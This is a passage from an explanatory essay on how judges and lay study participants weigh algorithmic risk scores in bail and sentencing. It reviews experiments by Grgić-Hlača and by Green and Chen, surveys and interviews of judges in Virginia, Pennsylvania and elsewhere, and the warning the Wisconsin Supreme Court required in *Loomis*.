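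People's stated opinions of algorithms poorly predicted how they used them. One participant wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed every initial prediction to match the algorithm's. Others praised algorithms but gave the advice little or no weight. Judges who say they distrust a risk score may therefore still rely on it, and a warning could make them express more doubt without changing their decisions.

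Every group in the study received advice, so the study compares sources of advice and cannot measure how much an algorithm changes decisions overall. It also presented the algorithm favorably, as the work of computer scientists and criminal justice researchers who had analyzed thousands of records.

### How rarely advice changed a lay prediction

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, paid 103 people a flat £2 each to take part online. Most had served on a jury. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of Broward County defendants and predicted whether each defendant would commit a crime within two years. After each prediction, participants saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer. The researchers had built the program to resemble COMPAS and told participants that it was right 68 percent of the time.

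Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 percent. That figure understates the advice's influence, because they already agreed with the program 72 percent of the time and had no reason to change those answers. When they disagreed, they switched to the program's answer about 23 percent of the time. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, to 77 percent. Adherence rose by the same amount when Dane County's commissioner saw the PSA. The match is partly luck, since the tasks were so different, but in both cases people kept most of their own opinions.

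Accuracy rose only from 60.2 to 61.6 percent, so participants would have done better to copy the program every time.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that advice had more effect when it predicted no new crime, because participants made 260 changes in that direction and 130 in the other. A simpler explanation may be that participants initially predicted new crimes much more often than the program did, so they had many more chances to move toward leniency. In 1,149 answers, only the participant predicted a crime, and the advice reduced these disagreements by 18 percent. In 309 answers, only the program predicted a crime, and the advice reduced these disagreements by 26 percent. Among people who disagreed with the program, a prediction of crime was therefore, if anything, more persuasive.

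In a second study, the researchers told new participants after each case whether the defendant had in fact reoffended. The feedback did not make them follow the program's advice more often, even when the program was mostly right in the early cases. One likely reason is that the program's advantage was hard to notice, since over 50 cases it was right about 34 times and a typical participant about 30 times. Each version of the study also had only 20 participants, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

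In a third study, some participants gained 20 pence for each correct prediction and lost 20 for each mistake, which did not change how they used the advice. Others lost 50 pence for one kind of mistake and 10 for the other. Those who lost more for wrongly predicting a crime predicted fewer crimes, and those who lost more for missing one predicted more, but neither group became more responsive to the program. In the simple model, the unequal penalties changed the starting point, *a*, and left the weight on the advice, *w*, roughly unchanged.

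The program's influence increased only when people were paid to agree with it. Those people changed about 14 to 16 percent of their predictions, roughly twice the share in the first study. This fits Albright's argument that Kentucky judges followed recommendations partly to avoid blame.

### Race, and telling a good prediction from a bad one

Ben Green and Yiling Chen, computer scientists at Harvard, found a much larger influence in an experiment reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). In June 2018, they had 554 online workers each read descriptions of 25 real defendants and estimate the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. A random half of the workers also saw predictions from a tool that Green and Chen had built to be about as accurate as the PSA. Workers earned $2 plus up to $2 more for accuracy.

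Green and Chen calculated influence much as Kennedy's team did, using the average estimate of people who had not seen the score as the starting point. The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own opinion. This result differs from those of the other studies partly because Green and Chen's participants saw the score before answering and could adjust their estimates in small steps. In a yes-or-no task, someone whose private estimate falls from 80 to 60 percent still gives the same answer.

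The score influenced participants more for Black defendants than for white ones, but only when it was higher than people would have guessed without it. In those cases its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When the score was lower than the unaided guess, its influence was about 0.6 for both. A score above the unaided guess raised the estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a small difference that could be due to chance.

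Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score more often for Black defendants (30 percent of predictions) than for white defendants (22 percent). This difference did not depend on race itself once Green and Chen accounted for the defendant's record. Participants tended to go above the score for people with more arrests and convictions, which the tool had already counted, and the Black defendants had longer records on average. The same double counting could happen in any court where the judge sees both the file and the score.

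In a larger experiment with similar pay, Green and Chen (2019) tested several ways of presenting the score to 1,156 online workers (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*). Each worker estimated the risk of 40 defendants. Green and Chen graded each estimate by subtracting its squared error from 1, so a perfect estimate earned 1. If a defendant stayed out of trouble, an estimate of 30 percent earned 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

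| What participants saw | Average grade | Gap in influence between Black and white defendants when the score was higher than unaided guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | – |
| Score with the case | 0.774 | 0.38 |
| Score after making a first estimate | 0.782 | 0.07 |
| Score with the case, then the real outcome | 0.751 | 0.38 |
| The tool alone | 0.803 | – |

Making people commit to an estimate before they saw the score gave the best predictions and nearly closed the racial gap. Their first estimates were also better than those of people who never saw a score, and those estimates improved over the 40 cases. Participants were evidently learning from the tool how to judge defendants without it. The same kind of learning may have made the comparison in Dane County less clear.

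Telling participants the real outcome removed almost all the benefit of the score. Each outcome was either yes or no, and participants began to give estimates of 0 or 100 percent. If a defendant has a 30 percent chance of getting into trouble, an estimate of 30 percent earns 0.79 on average, while an estimate of 0 earns only 0.70 because it earns nothing when trouble occurs. After the first case, the share of estimates that matched the tool's fell from 43 percent to an average of 26 percent.

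In both experiments, participants could not tell how accurate the tool was. Their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to its performance on the cases they had seen or, in the version with a first estimate, tended to be higher when it had performed worse. They also did not rely on it more when its prediction was good. Explaining which facts had raised or lowered the score did not solve the problem.

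Green and Chen point out that the *Loomis* court expected judges to use discretion with each defendant's score, which assumes that judges can recognize when a score deserves less weight. Their evidence against that assumption is weaker than it looks, because all participants used the same tool and its accuracy differed between them mostly by chance, depending on which defendants they were assigned. Most participants also never learned the outcomes, so nobody could have judged the tool well. Judges are seldom much better placed, though, since they also learn few outcomes.

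The racial pattern in the laboratory only partly matches the one in court records. Stevenson and Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges diverted Black defendants without a checked box slightly less often than white defendants with the same score. Green and Chen also cite an analysis of Broward County in which judges penalized Black defendants more than white ones for crossing into a higher risk category. In Kentucky, however, most of the racial gap arose because judges with more white defendants changed their practice more, which cannot happen in an experiment that draws everyone's cases from the same pool. In Dane County, the PSA had no clear effect on racial differences. McPhee and colleagues found no sign that race changed how the risk label affected decisions, and their participants rated the white boy slightly more likely to reoffend. But they excluded many participants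 for failing attention checks, especially among those who had read about a Black boy, so the groups they compared were no longer fully random. Unequal responses to the same score plausibly cause some of the disparity in court records, but not all of it.

### Risk against other aims

Most of the lay studies asked participants for predictions rather than the decisions a judge has to make. Green and Chen studied decisions in an experiment with 2,140 laypeople, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). Some of them decided whether to release defendants before trial, with or without a risk score. The score improved participants' predictions but also made them more sensitive to risk in their decisions.

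Seeing a score can also make participants give risk more weight relative to the harm of detention, even when their estimate of the risk stays the same. For example, a participant might release someone with a perceived risk of 40 percent because the person could lose a job while in jail, but choose jail after seeing a score of 40 percent. Green and Chen estimated that this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. In a parallel task about government loans, seeing the score made participants more cautious and reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 percent.

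This resembles the first explanation Skeem and colleagues gave for their judges' sentences. The two studies support each other, since one used real judges and the other had a much larger sample. If the shift occurs in court, a warning that the tool is often wrong would address only part of the problem, because seeing a score could lead even a judge who doubts it to think more about risk and less about everything else.

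### From the experiment to the courtroom

Professionals and laypeople have responded similarly when researchers gave them the same task. Kennedy and colleagues compared their sample of professionals with an earlier national sample of laypeople. The professionals gave the advice less than half weight in 79 percent of responses, and the laypeople did so in 72 percent. Both groups gave about 6 points more weight to an algorithm than to a judge. This similarity makes the lay findings a more credible guide to how people combine a number with their own opinion. None of these studies made the same comparison for judges alone, and judges may differ from paralegals and police.

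Grgić-Hlača and colleagues justify testing laypeople by arguing that judges bring different experiences and local customs to the task. But with enough judges, random assignment spreads those differences evenly between the groups, as in the study by Skeem and colleagues. The better reason to test laypeople is that they are available in large numbers.

General habits of reasoning are the most likely to carry over from laypeople to judges. These include counting a criminal record twice, interpreting the word "high" in different ways, and struggling to judge a tool without seeing outcomes. They do not depend on being an amateur. Legal training might reduce some of these errors, but none of the experiments shows that it does.

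The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. Green and Chen's participants read five facts about a defendant, plus race and gender, so the score was a large part of what they knew. A sentencing judge has a long report, has seen the defendant, and has heard from both lawyers. The defense can point out that a high score rests on one missed hearing, and the prosecutor can use the same score to argue for jail. The weight of 0.61 and the swing in the wealth experiment would probably be smaller in a contested sentencing.

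Bail decisions can be closer in speed to those in experiments, as in Kentucky, where they are made in brief phone calls, but online participants were faster still. Half of the participants in Green and Chen's first experiment assessed 25 defendants and completed two surveys in 12 minutes or less. Working through so many cases in a row may encourage people to adopt a routine, such as always starting from the score. A judge with one difficult sentencing that afternoon would have less reason to rely on a routine.

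The harm from feedback in the second experiment probably does not extend to judges. It arose because participants had to state a percentage and learned the outcome seconds later, and judges do neither.

The lack of real consequences in these experiments could make people's reliance on scores look higher or lower than it would be among judges. Online workers will never meet the defendant, so they may accept a score that a judge would question. But they also lack a judge's political reasons for following it. Small penalties did not change reliance in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, but the risk of losing 50 pence is not comparable to a judge's risk of losing an election.

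## What judges say about risk scores, and what observers saw

Researchers can count how often judges depart from a risk score but usually have to guess why, so some have asked judges and a few have watched them in court. Their findings suggest six explanations: distrust or ignorance of the tool, overlap with information already in the file, disagreement about aims, protection from blame, a lack of treatment places, and local office routine. Each should produce a different pattern in court records, so researchers can check judges' accounts against their decisions.

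### What Virginia's judges reported

Between November 2017 and January 2018, Garrett, Monahan and their colleagues mailed an anonymous questionnaire to all 161 of Virginia's circuit court judges, who handle the state's felony cases. The chief justice wrote a cover letter encouraging them to take part. Eighty-five replied, or 53 percent. *Judging Risk* gives their answers:

| Answer | Share of judges |
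|---|---|
| Sentences for drug and property crimes should reflect the risk of new crimes as well as the seriousness of this one | 8 in 10 |
| Familiar or very familiar with the tool | 8 in 10 |
| Always or almost always consider its result | about half |
| Usually consider it | about a third |
| Rely equally on the tool and on experience | about half |
| Rely mainly on experience | about a third |
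| Local alternatives to incarceration are less than adequate | 7 in 10 |
| More alternatives would change their sentencing | three-quarters |

Going by these answers, most judges used the tool regularly, but their sentences are harder to reconcile with regular use. In fiscal year 2016, judges diverted 42 percent of the offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion and 23 percent of the others. If most judges had given the checked box much weight, offenders just below the cutoff should have received more lenient sentences than those just above it, even if judges considered some recommendations and rejected them. Stevenson and Doleac could not detect such a difference in most of the later years, though they could have missed a small one. Perhaps judges who use the tool were more likely to return the questionnaire, or perhaps some counted a glance at the box as considering the recommendation.

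Judges also differed widely in how often they diverted low-risk offenders. One diverted 7 percent and another 85 percent. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can link its answers to these judges and learn whether the first distrusts the tool, has no drug clinic nearby or knows little about the tool.

### Distrust and ignorance

One Virginia judge wrote, "I pay very little attention to the [risk assessment] worksheets," and compared them to psychics. *Assessing Risk* reports that about 12 percent of judges objected to the goals or use of risk assessment at sentencing, or preferred their own judgment.

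Other judges knew little about the tool. *Risk and Resources* (Metz, Monahan and colleagues, 2019) drew on follow-up interviews with 24 Virginia judges. Some embraced the tool, while others did not know what it was for or what evidence supported it. New judges get two slides about it in a 26-slide training session, and no further training.

Ignorance was much more common in Pennsylvania, where the legislature ordered a sentencing tool in 2010 and courts began using one in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) approached 86 criminal judges and interviewed 15, in five counties including Philadelphia and Allegheny, the state's two most populous. She also spoke with three probation officers and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission.

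Pennsylvania's tool gives an offender 0 to 18 points for age, gender, criminal record and current offense. After years of protest from activists, lawyers and academics, the commission decided not to show judges the score. Instead, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information" if the offender's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a presentence report, which the commission hoped would help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison.

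Only two of the 15 judges regularly looked at this entry, and neither could remember it ever affecting whether they ordered a report. Thirteen had some misconception about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form, and one, who didn't believe the county had such a tool, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training for 2020, but the pandemic derailed it.

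If judges distrust a tool or don't know it exists, introducing it should leave their decisions unchanged. This happened in Pennsylvania, where the commission's own analysis found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports. Kentucky was different. Albright estimated that judges there were using the risk categories in about 80 percent of cases even before the law required it. They overrode most recommendations to release, so many of them must have been using the tool and still disagreeing with it.

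Pruss argues that distrust was a secondary reason even in Pennsylvania. Four of her judges were vocal supporters of risk assessment, but only one of the four regularly consulted this tool. Over half of the 15 judges wanted different information, such as which sentences reduce reoffending, how the tool had calculated the result, or a plain label of low, moderate or high. The commission had made the tool less controversial by hiding information that some judges would have used.

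In other courts, distrust has had more to do with power. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021) draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Staff in both places resented predictive tools because they feared the tools would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. They resisted quietly, by dragging their feet or by corrupting the data in a system so that its output was useless. Christin told Stanford News (2017) that many judges and prosecutors did not use the scores, and that court employees questioned the reliability of tools made by private companies. A former prosecutor told her that "the output is only as good as the input."

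If court staff quietly resist risk scores, some forms should be missing and scores should bunch on one side of a cutoff. In Virginia, 12 percent of eligible offenders had no worksheet on record in 2016. Of those cases, 62 percent involved a written plea agreement, compared with 39 percent of the rest, so staff probably skipped many of the forms because the sentence was already settled. Stevenson and Doleac also found no sign that officials had adjusted scores to move offenders across the cutoff. Quiet resistance may be common in some courts, but it did not visibly distort Virginia's scores.

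### A score that repeats the file

A judge may also ignore a score because it adds nothing. Nearly half of the judges in Pruss's study thought the presentence reports themselves added nothing. In many counties, including the two largest, the reports contained only what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. The tool could only suggest ordering a report, so it was of little use to these judges.

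*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan 2024) reports something similar about bail. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, or 44 percent of the judges who held pretrial hearings there. The study also included 46 interviews with pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and 50 hours of observation in one of the courts. One judge found a score most useful when it was very high or very low, because a middling score only confirmed what she expected. Another relied on scores most when he had rushed into court without reading the file.

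If scores mostly repeat what is in the file, we would expect judges to agree with them nearly as often without seeing them. This happened in Dane County's trial, where judges' decisions agreed with the PSA 70 percent of the time without it and 75.5 percent of the time with it. We would also expect judges to rely on a score more when they know less about the case. That fits what these two judges said, but none of the court records show how much a judge had read.

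A score changes few decisions because it duplicates what the judge can already conclude from the file. That doesn't explain overrides, since a judge who agrees with the score has no reason to depart from it.

*Judging Risk* reports Richard Berk's finding that Pennsylvania's parole board released about the same proportion of prisoners with or without forecasts from a machine-learning tool. This could mean that the board ignored the forecasts or that it already relied on the same facts, and researchers can easily confuse the two. But 58 percent of the people the board released reoffended within two years, compared with a predicted 27 percent for those the tool would have released, so if the board was using the same facts, it was evidently reaching different conclusions from them.

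### Disagreement about aims

Some judges accept that a score predicts new arrests but give more weight to other facts about the defendant. Most judges in Pruss's study said that the general risk of reoffending was not central to their sentences, except in sex crime cases. They paid more attention to whether a defendant was becoming more violent, had a job or used drugs. About half worried that the tool did not account for the defendant's humanity, a concern that a formerly incarcerated adviser to the study had also raised.

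A judge called Garcia in Esthappan's study departed from scores in both directions. She dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because the score rested on a long criminal history. She also thought low scores understated the danger posed by people caught with high-capacity gun magazines. Several months after the interview, Esthappan watched her use a standard script to get through six cases in half an hour. In the seventh, a felony battery case involving a high-capacity magazine, a public defender cited his client's low score to argue for release, and Garcia interrupted him to order detention.

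Overrides of this kind cluster around particular charges and types of defendant, as expected. *Judging Risk* describes a journalist's 2016 review of more than 1,500 Chicago cases, in which judges departed from the tool's recommendation 85 percent of the time. They set bail for 98 percent of people charged with possessing a gun, while the tool recommended it in about 5 percent of those cases. In Virginia, overrides clustered around young offenders, whom judges treated leniently.

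Overrides can cluster for reasons other than a disagreement about aims. A score for new arrests counts a shooting and a shoplifting alike, so a judge could believe a low score and still think even a small chance of a shooting justifies jail. A judge could also believe that the tool underestimates the risk from people with guns. Court records don't show which of these motives a judge had, although they make careless or random overriding an unlikely explanation. Few judges in Virginia can be rejecting the aim of preventing crime altogether, since 8 in 10 said risk should count.

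### Protection from blame

Esthappan's central finding is that judges cite a score when it supports their decision and pass over it when it does not. In most of the hearings Esthappan observed, the judge opened by saying that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When the score was inconvenient, judges said "despite the [risk score]" and gave a brief reason for departing from it. A judge called Hall admitted that he sometimes cited the score to justify releasing someone the victim wanted locked up. Another described a judge's "worst nightmare" as releasing a defendant who then hurts someone.

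Esthappan concludes that judges use scores to justify punitive decisions, but the examples better support the broader claim that judges use scores selectively. Hall used the score to justify release, and Garcia jailed the man with the magazine despite his score. Esthappan also reports that judges face no political consequences for being harsher than a score suggests. If so, they need the score as political protection mainly when they are lenient.

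If judges follow scores to protect themselves from blame, a recommendation to release should influence them even when it gives them no new information. Albright found this in Kentucky among misdemeanor defendants with no risk points, and the "political cover" explanation for Virginia's sex offender sentences follows the same logic. Fear of blame should also make judges override recommendations more often to detain people than to release them. Kentucky's judges often required money bail against the recommendation, as this predicts, but when Dane County's commissioner disagreed with the PSA, the commissioner was usually more lenient.

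In a national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan summarizes, 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, while 79 percent said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. So at least 16 percent often decided in line with a tool without often agreeing with its scores. They may want protection from blame, or they may reach the same decision for reasons of their own. DeMichele and colleagues later interviewed judges in courts that use the PSA for *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021). According to Esthappan, those judges valued the scores but doubted their accuracy, and these doubts affected how they used the scores from case to case.

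Protection from blame may also help explain why Pennsylvania's judges had so little interest in their tool. A judge can defend a lenient sentence to an angry victim by saying that the defendant scored as low risk, but not by citing the words "Additional Information."

### Too few places in treatment

Virginia's judges often said they agreed with a recommendation but had nowhere to send the offender. One reported that the local mental health service took thirteen weeks to hold a first interview. Another said several counties in the circuit had no inpatient treatment. *Judging Risk* also cites a four-state survey on juvenile justice in which judges were particularly likely to override recommendations when few placements were available.

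If a shortage of treatment limits diversion, diversion should be more common where there is more treatment, and the study of Virginia's treatment resources found that it was. The likelihood that judges gave low-risk offenders an alternative without jail rose from 44 percent in the circuits with the fewest resources to 71 percent in those with the most.

The sentences judges imposed suggest that the shortage of treatment is only part of the explanation. Among low-risk offenders whom Virginia's judges diverted in 2016, 86 percent received supervised probation, 47 percent went to jail instead of prison, and only 20 percent received drug or alcohol treatment (many received more than one of these). Most diversions therefore did not depend on a treatment place. Judges can order probation without a clinic nearby, though they may be more willing to do so if one will take the offender.

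A shortage of local services can also affect bail decisions, and more accurate risk scores would not fix that shortage. One of Esthappan's judges said she imposed restrictive conditions more often than she wanted to because her county had no mental health clinic and no place for homeless people to go.

### Local office routine

Pruss found that judges had settled habits about presentence reports before the tool arrived. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never. These habits varied by county, as did the contents of the reports. A report could take 60 days or longer, so following the tool's advice could keep a low-risk defendant in jail longer than the offense deserved. One judge refused to let someone wait eight more weeks "because some computer program said so." One probation officer had feared getting more orders than the department could handle,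 and was thankful that this never happened.

Procedures can also alter a recommendation before a judge acts on it. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes the personal, professional and organizational pressures that lead pretrial officers to override the tool. A judge who follows a recommendation that an officer has changed is agreeing with the officer. *Risk Roulette* (Robson, 2024), a dissertation on lawyers and pretrial risk scores, argues that researchers have focused on judges' demographics and attitudes and neglected the laws and procedures that shape what judges can do with a score. Personal contact matters too, as Esthappan's judges were most skeptical in the county where they hardly knew the officers who prepared the scores.

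If routine matters, judges in different places should treat similar defendants differently. The share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative sentence ranged from 22 to 67 percent across Virginia's judicial circuits, and differences between judges and counties accounted for most of Kentucky's racial gap. Both patterns are consistent with routine, but they would also appear if places differed in their defendants, politics or treatment programs. Routine also can't explain all of the variation. It should make judges in the same courthouse alike, but RAND's researchers found that half the variation in adherence was unrelated to anything they had observed about the judges, including the area each one represented.

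One way to change judges' routines is to make overriding a recommendation more work. Six in ten of Virginia's judges thought that requiring a written reason for rejecting a recommendation would lead to more diversion, but two-thirds opposed the idea. One judge estimated that it would add 3 to 10 minutes to each sentencing with a rejection. Kentucky judges continued to override most recommendations under a token requirement, which suggests that such a requirement is not enough.

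### What judges cannot know about their own decisions

Judges can report some things reliably. For example, a judge who can't find the recommendation on the form is not relying on it. But some judges declined Pruss's invitation because they knew too little about the tool, so her sample probably overstates how many judges knew about it and used it.

Judges are much less able to say how far a score they did see influenced them. Suppose a judge sees that a defendant scored 8 out of 10, decides that he is dangerous, and later tells a researcher that the score only confirmed her view. She may be right, but she already knew the score when she read about his missed hearings and old assault charge, and they may have seemed more serious than they would have if the score had been 3. Psychologists call this influence of an initial number anchoring. She can't compare her decision with the one she would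 have made without the score. The trial judge in *Loomis* was in the same position when he said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

In one version of Green and Chen's experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the risk score. A judge who does the same has a record for comparison, but none of the judges in these interviews had kept one.

Public statements can also overstate a score's influence. Some of Esthappan's judges cited a score to defend a decision they wanted to make for other reasons. Esthappan suggests analyzing courtroom transcripts to measure how scores affect decisions. Transcripts would show when judges mention a score, but not whether it affected the decision, and they could miss scores that influenced judges who never mentioned them.

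Judges also tend to see themselves as exceptions. Nine of Pruss's 15 judges remarked that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven said their own sentencing was better than other judges'.

A judge can also be sincerely wrong about a tool's effects. One Virginia judge supported the worksheet because courts used it "to reduce and not increase incarceration recommendations." That describes the rules accurately, but Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences became longer for offenders with high scores. No judge could have noticed this from the bench, because it emerged only when researchers compared thousands of sentences from before and after the tool was introduced.

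## The warning Wisconsin requires and what courts have made of it

Eric Loomis argued that judges should never consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing. He claimed that using the score violated his right to due process because the secret formula kept him from checking the score's accuracy, he was judged by the behavior of a group, and the score took his gender into account. In July 2016 all seven justices of the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him, holding that judges could still consider the score but restricting how they could use it. The justices also required every presentence report with a COMPAS risk assessment to include a written advisement that states the restrictions and gives five reasons for caution.

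### What the advisement contains

Under paragraph 98 of the opinion, judges may not use the score to decide whether an offender goes to jail or prison, or how severe the sentence is. They also may not treat it as the determinative factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Paragraph 99 requires them to explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

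Paragraph 100 requires the advisement to list the limitations and these five cautions, given here in paraphrase:

1. COMPAS is proprietary, and on that ground its maker has not disclosed how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
2. The scores come from data about groups, so they can pick out a high-risk group but not a particular high-risk person.
3. Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as likely to reoffend.
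4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study that checks it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
5. Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing. It was for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

In paragraph 101, the justices wrote that the advisement should be updated regularly and that a Wisconsin study would be a reason to remove or revise the fourth caution. They did not specify who should update it or how often.

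The limitations restrict what judges may use the score for. They seem to set *w*, the judge's reliance on the score, to zero when the judge chooses between prison and probation or decides the length of a prison term. The cautions give reasons to doubt the score, and the justices meant them to keep *w* from being too high wherever the judge may still use the score.

The limitations are hard to comply with because the choice between prison and probation often depends on whether the offender would be safe to supervise. Under paragraph 88, judges may consider the score on that question and may use a low score to divert someone who would otherwise go to prison. Suppose two burglars' cases are identical except that one scores 2 and the other 9. The judge diverts the low scorer and sends the high scorer to prison. Paragraph 88 permits the diversion, but paragraph 98 forbids using the score to determine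 who goes to prison, as the judge did here.

The two paragraphs are consistent if "determine" means "settle without other sufficient reasons." A judge may then consider the score as long as the other facts would have justified the sentence. But in a close case, the other facts could justify more than one sentence, so any weight given to the score can change the outcome. Law professor Christopher Slobogin raised this problem in a ProPublica article that Urban Milwaukee republished as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. He said that, all else equal, a high score makes someone "much less likely" to avoid incarceration.

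### How the cautions are supposed to work

The justices required the cautions partly to keep judges from giving the score "undue weight." They work only if a judge reads them, understands them, changes how much he or she trusts the score, and sentences differently as a result.

Judges may not even read or understand the warning. Every COMPAS report should carry the same text, so a judge who sentences several people a week may soon skip it. Terms such as "cross-validation" and "re-normed" may also mean little to a judge without training in statistics.

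A judge who understands the advisement still has to work out what to change. Most of the cautions give no hint of whether a particular score is too high or too low:

| Caution | Which way it suggests adjusting |
|---|---|
| Secret formula | Neither, since a hidden flaw could raise or lower the score |
| Group data | Neither, since a person may be more or less dangerous than the group |
| Minority offenders | The score may be too high for a minority defendant |
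| National sample, no Wisconsin study | Neither, since a local sample could move the score up or down |
| Not developed for sentencing | Neither, but the score deserves more weight on treatment and supervision than on punishment |

None of the five cautions indicates how much a judge should adjust a risk score. Two judges could accept all five, yet one might ignore a defendant's score of 8 while the other might treat it as a 7.

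The advisement cautions that scores may be too high for minority offenders, but a judge can't easily act on that. Discounting the score only for Black defendants would mean sentencing partly by race, which Wisconsin law forbids. The judge could trust the score less for everyone, but that wouldn't correct a different error among white defendants. The opinion cites an analysis of Broward County, Florida, in which COMPAS wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than it did Black defendants. Northpointe disputes that analysis. The advisement mentions only the concern about minority offenders.

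Other parts of the opinion contain facts that would have been more useful to judges. The Department of Corrections had explained that some offenders who have never committed a violent offense score medium or high for violence because they are young and unemployed, were first arrested at an early age, and have a history of failure on supervision. A judge who knew this could question a high violence score for a 20-year-old shoplifter. The department also expected its staff to disagree with risk assessments in about 10 percent of cases.

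The justices also cited studies from New York and California that found the general recidivism score acceptably accurate, although the California study found that the violence score fell short of the usual standard. The required warning omits these findings, so judges receive reasons to doubt the score but no measure of how well it predicts.

### A caution that was already out of date

The caution about the national sample was already wrong for new assessments when the court imposed it. In a memo to staff, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), the Wisconsin Department of Corrections announced that from January 25, 2016, COMPAS would compare adults with other Wisconsin offenders. The court ruled almost six months after that date. The main new comparison group contained 76,776 assessments, and the department compared men only with men and women only with women. The change did not apply to earlier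 assessments such as Loomis's, which may be why the opinion does not mention it.

The switch could move some people into a different risk category. Suppose a man's answers put him above 65 percent of the national group, which gives him a 7, or medium risk. If Wisconsin's offenders generally have less serious records, the same answers might put him above 75 percent of them, which would give him an 8, or high risk.

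A judge who knew only that the sample was national could not have predicted the direction of such a change. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, an undated draft, found that people under community supervision in Wisconsin had lower scores than the national group and people in the state's prisons had higher scores. The department's analysts attributed this to the makeup of the national group, which combined people in prison and jail with people on probation and parole. The kind of offender in the comparison group seems to have affected the scores more than the state did.

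Norming, which means choosing a new comparison group, is different from validation, which checks whether people with higher scores reoffend more often. The court was therefore still right to warn that Wisconsin had not validated COMPAS. It is unclear whether the department later changed the advisement's wording on either point.

Some local evidence has since appeared. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), an undergraduate thesis, used the department's data and found that people rated high-risk were more likely to return to incarceration than those rated low or medium. This supports the tool's basic ranking, but it doesn't directly test how well COMPAS predicts crime, because people can also go back to prison for breaking the rules of their supervision.

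### The warning in Loomis's own file

Loomis's sentencing is an early example of how a judge responds to a written warning. His presentence report already warned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and the court later adopted both points as limitations.

The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that Loomis's high scores were among the "factors in determining the appropriate sentence." The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime and saying that Loomis's history and the risk tools suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend."

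The judge had the warning in his file and still cited the score on the question the warning covered, so the warning appears to have failed. The justices concluded the opposite. They reasoned that the judge knew about the limitations because the warning was in the report, and they found that he had given the score "little or no weight."

Their evidence included the other reasons he gave at sentencing and his later statement that COMPAS had made no difference, which he had no way to check. Even if he was right, the warning may have had nothing to do with it, because he might have given the score just as little weight without one.

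The judge had not seen the five cautions, because the court had not yet written them. The justices held that this did not matter either, since the cautions were partly meant to keep judges from giving the score too much weight, and he had given it hardly any. The case therefore offers no evidence that the cautions work, because either the justices were right and he was not relying too heavily on the score, or they were wrong and he relied on it despite a plainer warning than any of the five.

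### Considering a score and relying on it

Two Wisconsin Supreme Court justices agreed with the result but wrote separately about how judges should handle the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack objected that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it for the sentence, because reliance would violate due process. But the majority had quoted an earlier decision that a court is "free to rely on portions of the assessment."

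Roggensack seems to mean that a judge relies on the score when it determines the sentence and considers it when it is one factor among many. In the simple model, reliance is a matter of degree, and any *w* above zero is some reliance. Her rule therefore needs a threshold at which consideration becomes reliance, but she did not supply one. An appeal court also can't observe *w*, only the judge's explanation, so a judge can satisfy the rule by saying they "considered" the score.

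The majority required judges to state the reasons other than COMPAS that support the sentence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would also have required them to evaluate the tool itself on the record, including its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. She argued that this would keep judges informed about new research and give appeals courts something to review.

Her proposal would make it easier to see whether a judge had read and understood the advisement. A judge who had to explain why a score of 9 deserved weight for this defendant could not just cite the bar chart. But judges could try to meet the requirement with a stock sentence about the tool's weaknesses, which would be as easy to recite as the one about its validity that Esthappan heard at most hearings.

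Judges might also lack the knowledge to do what Abrahamson asked. She wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining the tool, but the court refused it over her dissent. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. A trial judge with a full calendar and no expert witness would usually know less.

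### Other readers of the warning

Critics doubted that the advisement would change much. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argued that it was an ineffective way to change how judges evaluate risk assessments. In another critique of the decision, Katherine Freeman wrote that the court offered "only a series of warning labels."

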